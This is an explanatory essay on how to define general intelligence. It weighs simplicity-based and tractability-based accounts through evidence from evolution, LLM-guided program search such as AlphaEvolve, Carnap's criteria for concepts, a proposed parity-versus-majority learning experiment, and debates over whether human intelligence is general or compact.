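Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that random mutations favour simple forms. A symmetric structure repeats the same part, so fewer genes have to take particular values and the others can vary freely. More genomes therefore produce it, just as more long strings begin with a short program than with a longer one. The probability that a random genome produces a form p should satisfy

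P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(p) − b),

where K̃(p) is a computable estimate of the form's description length, and a and b are constants that depend on how genes produce forms.

To separate this bias from selection, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles. Each genome was a string of bits that specified the tiles and which sides stick together. Every shape made of 16 tiles had the same, maximum fitness, so selection couldn't favor one of them over another. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes have the fourfold symmetry of a square or a pinwheel, yet those 17 made up about 30% of the outcomes. The frequencies closely matched those from a random sample of 100 million genomes.

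Johnston and colleagues found similar patterns in nature. In a set of 34,287 protein complexes, the most common arrangements of six parts were simple and highly symmetric. They also studied RNA, a molecule whose sequence affects how it folds. About three million structures are possible for sequences of 30 units, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. Structures that arose more often from random sequences also tended to appear more often in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. For sequences of 100 units, with structures grouped by broad shape, the correlation was 0.92.

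Johnston and colleagues found a similar result for behaviour over time in a model of how yeast cells control their division. They varied the model's 156 chemical parameters at random and recorded how the concentration of one molecular complex rose and fell. Simple curves were by far the most common, and the curve of ordinary yeast was the simplest and most frequent.

A frequent form can also prevail over a fitter one. Suppose form A gives a 1% advantage and arises once every 100 generations, while form B gives a 5% advantage and arises once every million. A new beneficial mutation spreads through a large population with a probability of roughly twice its advantage, so A will typically take over after about 5,000 generations, while B would need about 10 million. Martin, Camargo and Louis demonstrate this effect in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024),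 using biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed to illustrate the power of selection. They drew the figures for all 46,118,408 genomes in a fixed range and found that simple figures were far more frequent than complex ones. In simulated populations, a frequent figure could take over before a fitter but rarer one.

The simulations are strong evidence for the effect because they control fitness exactly. The evidence from proteins is weaker because selection may also have favoured symmetry. Johnston and colleagues also attribute some of the close match between proteins and tiles to chance. Louis, a co-author of both studies, says in Oxford Sparks' *Nature prefers symmetry and simplicity* that biologists have disputed the importance of such biases for decades. His group was still planning to test the theory on larger-scale development. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities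 via conditional complexity* calls the question of whether these biases steer evolution a hot topic of research.

Under the simplicity account, this evidence supports only part of what the mechanism reading requires. The process by which genes produce forms is generally not a universal computer, and the formula gives only an upper limit on how likely a form is, so a simple form can still be rare. Most of the data concern shapes, and a simple shape isn't the same as a simple rule for responding to the world. As with neural networks, there is evidence of a bias towards some kinds of simplicity, but no proof that this bias approximates the Solomonoff prior.

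### Evolution produced people

A more direct argument for calling evolution general is that it produced human beings. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls Darwinian evolution the first algorithm to generate general intelligence, meaning intelligence at about the human level. He proposes building AI-generating algorithms, which would learn to produce general AI with little human design. Such an algorithm would learn the AI system's structure and how the system should learn, and would generate environments for it to practise in. Clune argues that this is the only approach certain to work, because evolution has already produced general intelligence this way.

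But one success doesn't show that evolution reliably produces intelligence. People can only ask about the origin of intelligence on a planet where it has arisen, so they would observe a success whether it was likely or a fluke. Clune himself hopes to learn from AI-generating algorithms how often intelligence emerges under suitable conditions. He also describes evolution as "remarkably unintelligent" and says it needed "unfathomable amounts of computation".

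Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, attempts to estimate the cost. Suppose a learner with human abilities needs at least C bits of built-in information, and evolution can always find an improvement by changing at most R bits at once. If testing a candidate takes κ years for each useful bit that it has so far, the total cost is

½ · 2^R · κ · C² / R.

Raj assumes that C is 400 million, based on estimates of the useful information in the human genome, that R is 30, and that testing a complete learner takes 25 years. The total is then about 1.7 × 10^17 years of individual life, or 170 million years for a population of a billion. The finished learner needs only 25 years to learn what a person learns by age 25.

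The result depends almost entirely on R, and Raj has no evidence for the value of R. If R were 60, the result would be about 500 million times higher. The formula is more useful for showing that evolution can succeed only if an improvement is always a small change away.

That condition may fail for the wheel. Hänni points out that the wheel is a simple idea that people can invent by thinking, but that evolution struggles to produce one. Some bacteria have rotary motors that turn their tails, but no animal rolls on wheels. A limb halfway to being a wheel would probably be worse than an ordinary leg, and a freely turning part is hard to supply with blood and nerves. A person can skip the intermediate stages by working out what the finished wheel would do.

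A wheel is of little use to an animal on rough ground, so its absence may mean only that selection never favoured it. But the example still shows how evolution could fail to produce a simple and useful design if no series of small improvements leads to it.

Supporters of evolution's generality can say that it would find even such designs with enough time and a large enough population. Hänni considers a similar answer, "a sufficiently big evolution", to the question of which processes go on to do or understand very much. He says this answer is true but unsatisfying, because it doesn't indicate what makes a process fast. He then asks which structures would speed a process up, and lists many, including replication, learning from parents, language, writing and mathematical proof.

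His complaint also applies to formal definitions. With unlimited time, a machine that printed random programs would print any design that evolution could find. Evolution therefore can't count as much more general than random search under a definition that ignores time.

### Does a process inherit the generality of what it produces?

If people are generally intelligent, perhaps evolution is too, since it produced them. On this view, evolution did invent the wheel, through people. Valiant offers some support for treating a lineage and its living members as one long learning process. He regards an organism's knowledge as what its ancestors learned over billions of years plus what it has learned in its own lifetime.

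However, a rule that counts any process as general if it produces a general learner would include too much. Writing programs by tossing a coin would eventually produce a general learner, but nobody would call the coin tosses generally intelligent. A better rule would require the process to produce general learners reliably and in a feasible time.

A very slow process can pass a test of tractable generality that limits only how fast the required time grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a process always takes four billion years to produce a general learner, which then handles every new problem quickly. It passes this test because the four billion years don't increase with the size of the problem. It fails under the working definition, which requires a fixed time limit for physical systems. Natural selection might fail even the more lenient test, because it doesn't reliably produce general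 learners. Bacteria have been evolving for as long as the ancestors of humans have, but they have not become general learners.

How long evolution takes to solve a new problem also depends on its starting point. It may need billions of years if it starts from the first replicating molecules. If it starts from the present, people can often solve the problem within a lifetime, but then they do the learning and selection contributes almost nothing. Since the combined process solves new problems quickly only because it includes people, it makes more sense to call people general and to judge selection by what it can learn without them.

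### When a language model proposes the mutations

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is an evolutionary algorithm that includes a learner from the start. The learner is a language model, which reads earlier programs and their scores and proposes changes to the code. An automatic test scores each new program, and the better ones become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied repeatedly.

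Valiant's model allows mutations to come from any fast randomised program, which could include a language model that reads only the current genome. AlphaEvolve's language model also reads a description of the task, so it isn't limited to learning from correlations. Given the lamp problem and its data, it could propose a Gaussian elimination program in a single mutation, and the automatic test would only confirm that the program worked.

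DeepMind also tested versions without the evolutionary loop and versions that used only a small language model. Both did worse than the full system, so the loop and the quality of the language model both contribute to the results. The loop can be applied to any problem with an automatic score, but so can random search. The language model selects which of the countless possible changes to test, and it can do this for many kinds of problem because of what it learned in training.

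Later systems rely even more on the language model's choices. ShinkaEvolve, which the company Sakana AI released in 2025, found a record-breaking way to pack circles into a square after testing only about 150 programs. Deciding whether to keep or discard each program provides at most 150 bits of information in total, about as much as 19 characters of text. Numerical scores can provide more. Even so, most of the information in the final program must have come from the starting program and the language model, so if either the evolutionary search or the language model is general, it is the language model.

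## What could justify choosing one account over another?

Evolution fails at parity whether or not anyone calls it general. A definition can't change what a system can learn, but it can make such facts easier to state and use. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once also covered whales and seals. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that departs from the old usage but supports many more generalizations about the animals it covers.

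### Testing the accounts against Carnap's standards

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen applies Carnap's four standards to six kinds of definition and holds that a good definition shouldn't do badly on any of the standards.

A definition meets the standard of similarity if it fits most of the cases in which people already use the word. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres fails this standard, even though it is exact and easy to test. The simplicity account does much better, since it ranks simple agents roughly as most people would. It also avoids one of Chen's objections to defining intelligence by reward, which is that checking rewards at every step makes a child who takes one marshmallow now seem more intelligent than a child who waits for two. Legg and Hutter's score, Υ, counts total reward, so it favours waiting. Chen adds that the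 patient child may just have been lucky, but luck matters less when a score covers many environments.

The simplicity account fits ordinary usage less well when it ignores how much computation a task requires. Nobody thinks a person less intelligent for failing to guess a 128-bit encryption key, yet the failure lowers their Υ score. Chen reports a survey in which researchers and engineers judged nine definitions of intelligence. The most popular was Wang's, with 56% in agreement, which describes adapting to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Many experts therefore seem to include limited resources in what they mean by intelligence, as the tractability account does. But the tractability account also departs from ordinary usage, because its strict form excludes every physical device, including people, unless a fixed limit replaces the polynomial one.

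The simplicity account is more exact. Once someone names a universal computer, Υ has a definite value for every agent, though nobody can calculate it. The tractability account requires a "wide" class of environments, and Chen warns against definitions that rely on words such as "broad" or "complex", which people can interpret as they like. Naming a particular class removes this vagueness, as naming a computer does for Υ, but neither account specifies which class or computer to name.

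Carnap called a concept fruitful if it helps people state many general laws or, in mathematics, theorems. He thought quantities such as temperature are usually more fruitful than comparisons such as "warmer", and comparisons more fruitful than yes-or-no categories. That seems to favour Υ, which is a number. But he also noted that psychologists had given up some exactly defined quantities because nobody found laws connecting them to anything else. The same could happen to Υ, because nobody knows its value for any real system. The tractability account already has theorems that identify problems on which a given kind of learner will fail, before any test is run.

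In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives a similar defence of the assumption that agents maximise expected utility. She thinks a theory gains support when it is rich, explains things, connects with other fields and is useful, even if no single argument for its assumptions is conclusive. By that standard, the tractability account currently has the most support. However, its theorems belong to learning theory and would be just as useful if nobody called the successful learners intelligent.

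Carnap's fourth standard is the simplicity of the definition itself. Υ fits on one line, while the tractability account needs a class, a polynomial and two error allowances. Carnap gave this standard the least weight, and would use it mainly to choose between concepts that are about equally fruitful.

Carnap's work on probability suggests that the two accounts may not be rivals. Scholars had long argued over what probability is, and Carnap concluded that they were using one word for two concepts: the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and the frequency of an event in the long run. "General intelligence" may be ambiguous in a similar way. Someone who asks how well any mind could do is asking about an ideal, for which computing time is irrelevant, while someone who asks whether a new employee or a computer program will be able to learn an unfamiliar job cares very much how long it takes.

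### From gathering berries to writing code

Kosoy finds evidence for her approach in human history. Natural selection favoured people who could gather berries and escape lions, yet their descendants write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some guarantee of good performance in each environment, not just a good average over many.

If Anyone Builds It's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of an online companion to a book about AI, gives a similar example. A peregrine falcon would drown in the sea, and a sperm whale can't fly. People have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in machines they designed, although their distant ancestors rarely had to make anything more complicated than a spear.

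These successes would be hard to explain if the brain held only fixed responses to ancestral problems. But they don't establish a guarantee, which has to cover every environment in some class. Suppose people could learn only 60% of the environments in a class. They would probably take up the crafts they could learn and drop the others, so the historical record would look much the same as if they could learn them all. People also adapt environments to themselves. Programming languages, for example, use words and familiar symbols because their designers wanted people to be able to read them.

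Even a real guarantee wouldn't by itself favour tractability over simplicity. Solomonoff's predictor also has a guarantee for each computable source, but it can't run on any machine. People can learn to program in a few years, so a feasible learner must be able to meet any guarantee that covers them. This counts against AIXI as a model of human learning, but not against a preference for short, fast programs. If berry patches and computer code both have short descriptions in terms of objects and causes, a learner with that preference could do well at both. Kosoy's example therefore supports a limit on resources, but leaves open whether description length matters within that limit.

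### An experiment to separate the accounts

In everyday problems, rules with short descriptions are often also easy to learn, so success on these problems fits both accounts. An experimenter could separate the two properties by choosing which rules to test. In one such design, 11 of the lamp's 100 switches now matter. Under a majority rule, the lamp is on when at least six of the 11 switches are on. Under a parity rule, it is on when an odd number of them are on.

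There are about 1.4 × 10^14 ways to choose 11 switches from 100, so it takes about 47 bits to specify one set. If the 11 switches must be in a row, there are only 90 possible sets, and 7 bits are enough.

| Family of rules | Bits to specify one rule | How often the lamp matches a relevant switch | Queries for a learner that sees only averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of neighbouring switches | 7 | 62% | 100 |
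| Majority of any 11 switches | 47 | 62% | 100 |
| Parity of any 11 switches | 47 | 50% | At least 70 million |

The last entry assumes the averages are accurate to one part in a thousand. In all three families, the lamp is on for exactly half of the possible settings.

The two 47-bit families have the same description length, so comparing them tests the effect of learnability. Under a majority rule, a learner can ask how often each switch matches the lamp and keep the 11 that match more than half the time. Under a parity rule, no single switch gives such a clue. Comparing the two majority families tests the effect of description length, because one needs 40 more bits but the same 100 queries work for both. If description length determines success, learners should find the two 47-bit families about equally hard. If learnability from averages determines it, they should find the two majority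 families equally easy and the parity family much harder.

Whether description length predicts success depends on the learner. It does for a program that tests every possible set at a billion per second, which would need up to 40 hours for either 47-bit family and almost no time for the 7-bit one. Gaussian elimination, however, solves the parity family from about 110 examples and can't solve either majority family.

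For an ordinary fully connected network, half of the result follows from symmetry. If the starting weights are independent draws from the same distribution, renumbering the switches makes no difference to training on average. The network must therefore do equally well on average whether or not the 11 switches are neighbours, so the extra 40 bits have no effect. Known results on parity suggest that the third family would be much harder for it to learn. If so, learnability from averages is the better predictor for this kind of network. A network that takes account of the order of its inputs, as most language models do, might learn more easily when the switches are neighbours.

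An experimenter would have to repeat the test with many kinds of learner, including people, to find out which quantity predicts success more widely. The measure of learnability would also have to be independent of the learner being tested, since it would be circular to time how long a network takes to learn each family and then use those times to predict how well the same network does. The results would be evidence about which concept is more fruitful, but they couldn't prove either definition correct.

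*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) covers part of this design with an experiment that trained small networks on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The experiment looked at functions that answer "yes" to exactly half of all inputs, to rule out one source of easy success. The compressibility of a function's list of outputs, measured by a standard method, predicted the network's errors better than the balance of "yes" and "no" answers did. But the experiment didn't match the functions for learnability, and a function with a repetitive list may also be easy to learn from averages. The networks also did well on some functions that the compression method rated as complex as possible, so they were using patterns that the method missed.

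*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) cites a proof that if a learner always returns the shortest function that fits its data, its error grows with the description length of the true function. This agrees with the simplicity account, but only because the learner is designed to prefer short descriptions.

Even if experiments showed that networks succeed on simple functions because they favour such functions, their success on real problems would still need further explanation. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) points out that some simple patterns rarely arise, both in networks and in nature. The simple functions that networks favour may therefore differ from those that are common in nature, in which case a bias towards simplicity explains less of the networks' success.

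### Is human intelligence general?

The argument from human history assumes that people are generally intelligent. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people are good at what their ancestors needed for survival, such as moving around, and fail to notice how much they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. The essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly argues that people would probably score very low by AIXI's standard, because they would be hopeless at predicting a complicated program chosen at random.

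Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and to do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, partly because spreading a finite supply of energy over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. But this is a problem only if every task gets an equal share. If the first task gets half the energy, the second a quarter and so on, every task gets some. Legg and Hutter also weight tasks unequally, and a single method may serve many tasks.

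Goldfeder and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accuse them of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. On this view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

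Neither standard seems right. The standard in the reply is too lenient, because even a search through all programs could learn a great deal with unlimited time. The other standard is too strict, because nearly all possible functions are patternless tables that no learner can predict. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes the same objection to testing learners on randomly chosen programs, since nothing with limited computing power could predict them.

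Comparing how well different systems acquire new skills is more informative. *If Anyone Builds It* treats generality as a matter of degree and judges a system by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. Deep Blue could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, later worked for chess and Atari games too, but not for driving to a shop and buying milk. People can learn all of these things, even if they never play chess as well as a machine. The commenter who objected to random programs as a test adds that people became chemical engineers and programmers before evolution had produced a specialist in either field. Human intelligence can therefore be far more general than Deep Blue's without being universal.

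Adaptability, as Goldfeder and colleagues describe it, is close to the tractability account because it considers learning time and covers a limited range of tasks. Those tasks are meant to be the "important" ones, but "important" is no easier to define than "wide". *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges the same difficulty, saying there is no mature formal theory of generality because nobody has found a satisfactory way to quantify environments and challenges.

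### Does thinking have a final formula?

Hänni doubts that a theory could fully capture general intelligence. In the debate that Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published, he compares asking for a formula for thinking with asking for a formula for mathematics, or for the ultimate technology. People have kept finding new ways to think, and he expects this to continue indefinitely. He also doubts that a mind could get far by filling a fixed structure with new content, unless it built new structures out of that content. For instance, a mind that couldn't represent probabilities directly would probably find a roundabout way to use them.

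Bushnaq agrees that sophisticated methods of thought may have no common core, but he doesn't think a mind needs them to be reasonably general. He had puzzled for years over how an algorithm could generalise from old data to new data at all. He thinks Solomonoff induction at least shows how this is possible in principle.

Hänni set out his view at greater length in *an advent of thought*. A commenter there accepts that there are endlessly many concepts and strategies to learn, but replies that a finite learning algorithm can find them, and that human genes build one. There may be no best version of this algorithm. Suppose a learner sees A and then B. Whether it should expect C after seeing the full sequence only twice, or after seeing it 72 times and then two exceptions, depends on the environment, but many settings would allow the learner to succeed. The commenter gives the example of AlphaZero,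 a program that learned board games by playing against itself and became far better than people although nobody had found its ideal settings. Even if those settings had halved its 40 million practice games, they would have saved only about 12 hours.

The two views are compatible, because a definition of generality needn't list the methods that general learners use. Polynomial time, for example, is defined exactly, although nobody will ever list every useful fast algorithm. Hänni's view is a bigger problem for mechanism criteria, which require a particular way of learning, than for outcome criteria. It also gets weak support from the earlier result that, for any efficient predictor, another can learn everything the first can and more. The support is weak because the second predictor may learn only one extra, unimportant sequence.

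### One scale or many?

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts two views of intelligence. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity, and that we can compare all systems by how much of it they have. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each suited to a particular kind of creature and environment, and no common scale for comparing them.

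Desert ants, for example, find their way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. In a forest with obstacles and landmarks, this method would do very badly. Pluralists conclude that no way of navigating is best overall. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path, in different ways. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the description "planning a path" on what ants do.

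Oldenburg and colleagues also describe a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that suits its environment is intelligent, then every species that survives is intelligent too, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Chen similarly criticizes definitions based on adaptation because they may count bacteria as intelligent, or tardigrades that survive freezing.

Legg and Hutter's score is clearly realist, because its weights combine success in every environment into a single number. The tractability account allows some pluralism, because it can leave specialists such as a desert navigator and a forest navigator unranked against each other, while counting a learner that does both jobs as more general than either. A strict pluralist would still object to treating "getting home" as the same goal for all three.

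### One algorithm or a collection?

A generalist may take too much effort to build. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, and defines a system's power as their product. Suppose the same effort could produce scores of 10, 10 and 10, or of 20, 20 and 5, or of 100, 5 and 5. The products are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised system is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. The numbers are invented, and how much effort generality takes depends partly on how much different abilities have in common.

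*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts two hypotheses. The first is that general intelligence is compact, meaning that a single efficient method works across the problems that arise in the world. Getting better at prediction in one field should then help in others. The second is that general intelligence is an ensemble of many narrow methods, with a way to select, create and combine them, so improvement in one field may do little for the rest. The essay doesn't count AIXI as compact, even though AIXI has a short definition.

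The essay's evidence for the ensemble view comes mainly from the brain. Damage to one region can leave adults unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and a very rare condition leaves people able to recognise faces but not objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. However, in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille, which counts against this view.

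This evidence shows that a trained brain contains specialised parts, but a general learner could also produce such parts. A baby that sees mostly human faces has good reason to specialise in them. The brains of people born blind suggest that at least some of the specialisation comes from the data rather than the tissue. To test the compact hypothesis, researchers would need to measure how much practice in one field speeds up learning in another.

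An ensemble also needs a way to combine its parts. This is fairly easy when all the parts predict the same thing, because the system can give more weight to those that have made fewer mistakes. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives a harder case: someone planning an expedition like Columbus's has to divide their time between raising money at court, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Separate experts could advise on each task, but someone would still have to compare the value of an hour spent on each.

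Neither the simplicity account nor the tractability account requires general intelligence to be compact, but whether it is compact affects what a learner can achieve in practice. If 1,000 fields have nothing in common and each takes 1,000 hours to learn, learning all of them takes a million hours, more than the roughly 700,000 in an 80-year life. If each field after the first takes only a tenth as long, the total is about 101,000 hours. Under both Υ and the working definition of tractable generality, the learner starts afresh in every environment, so neither measure reflects the time saved unless a single long environment contains many fields in succession.
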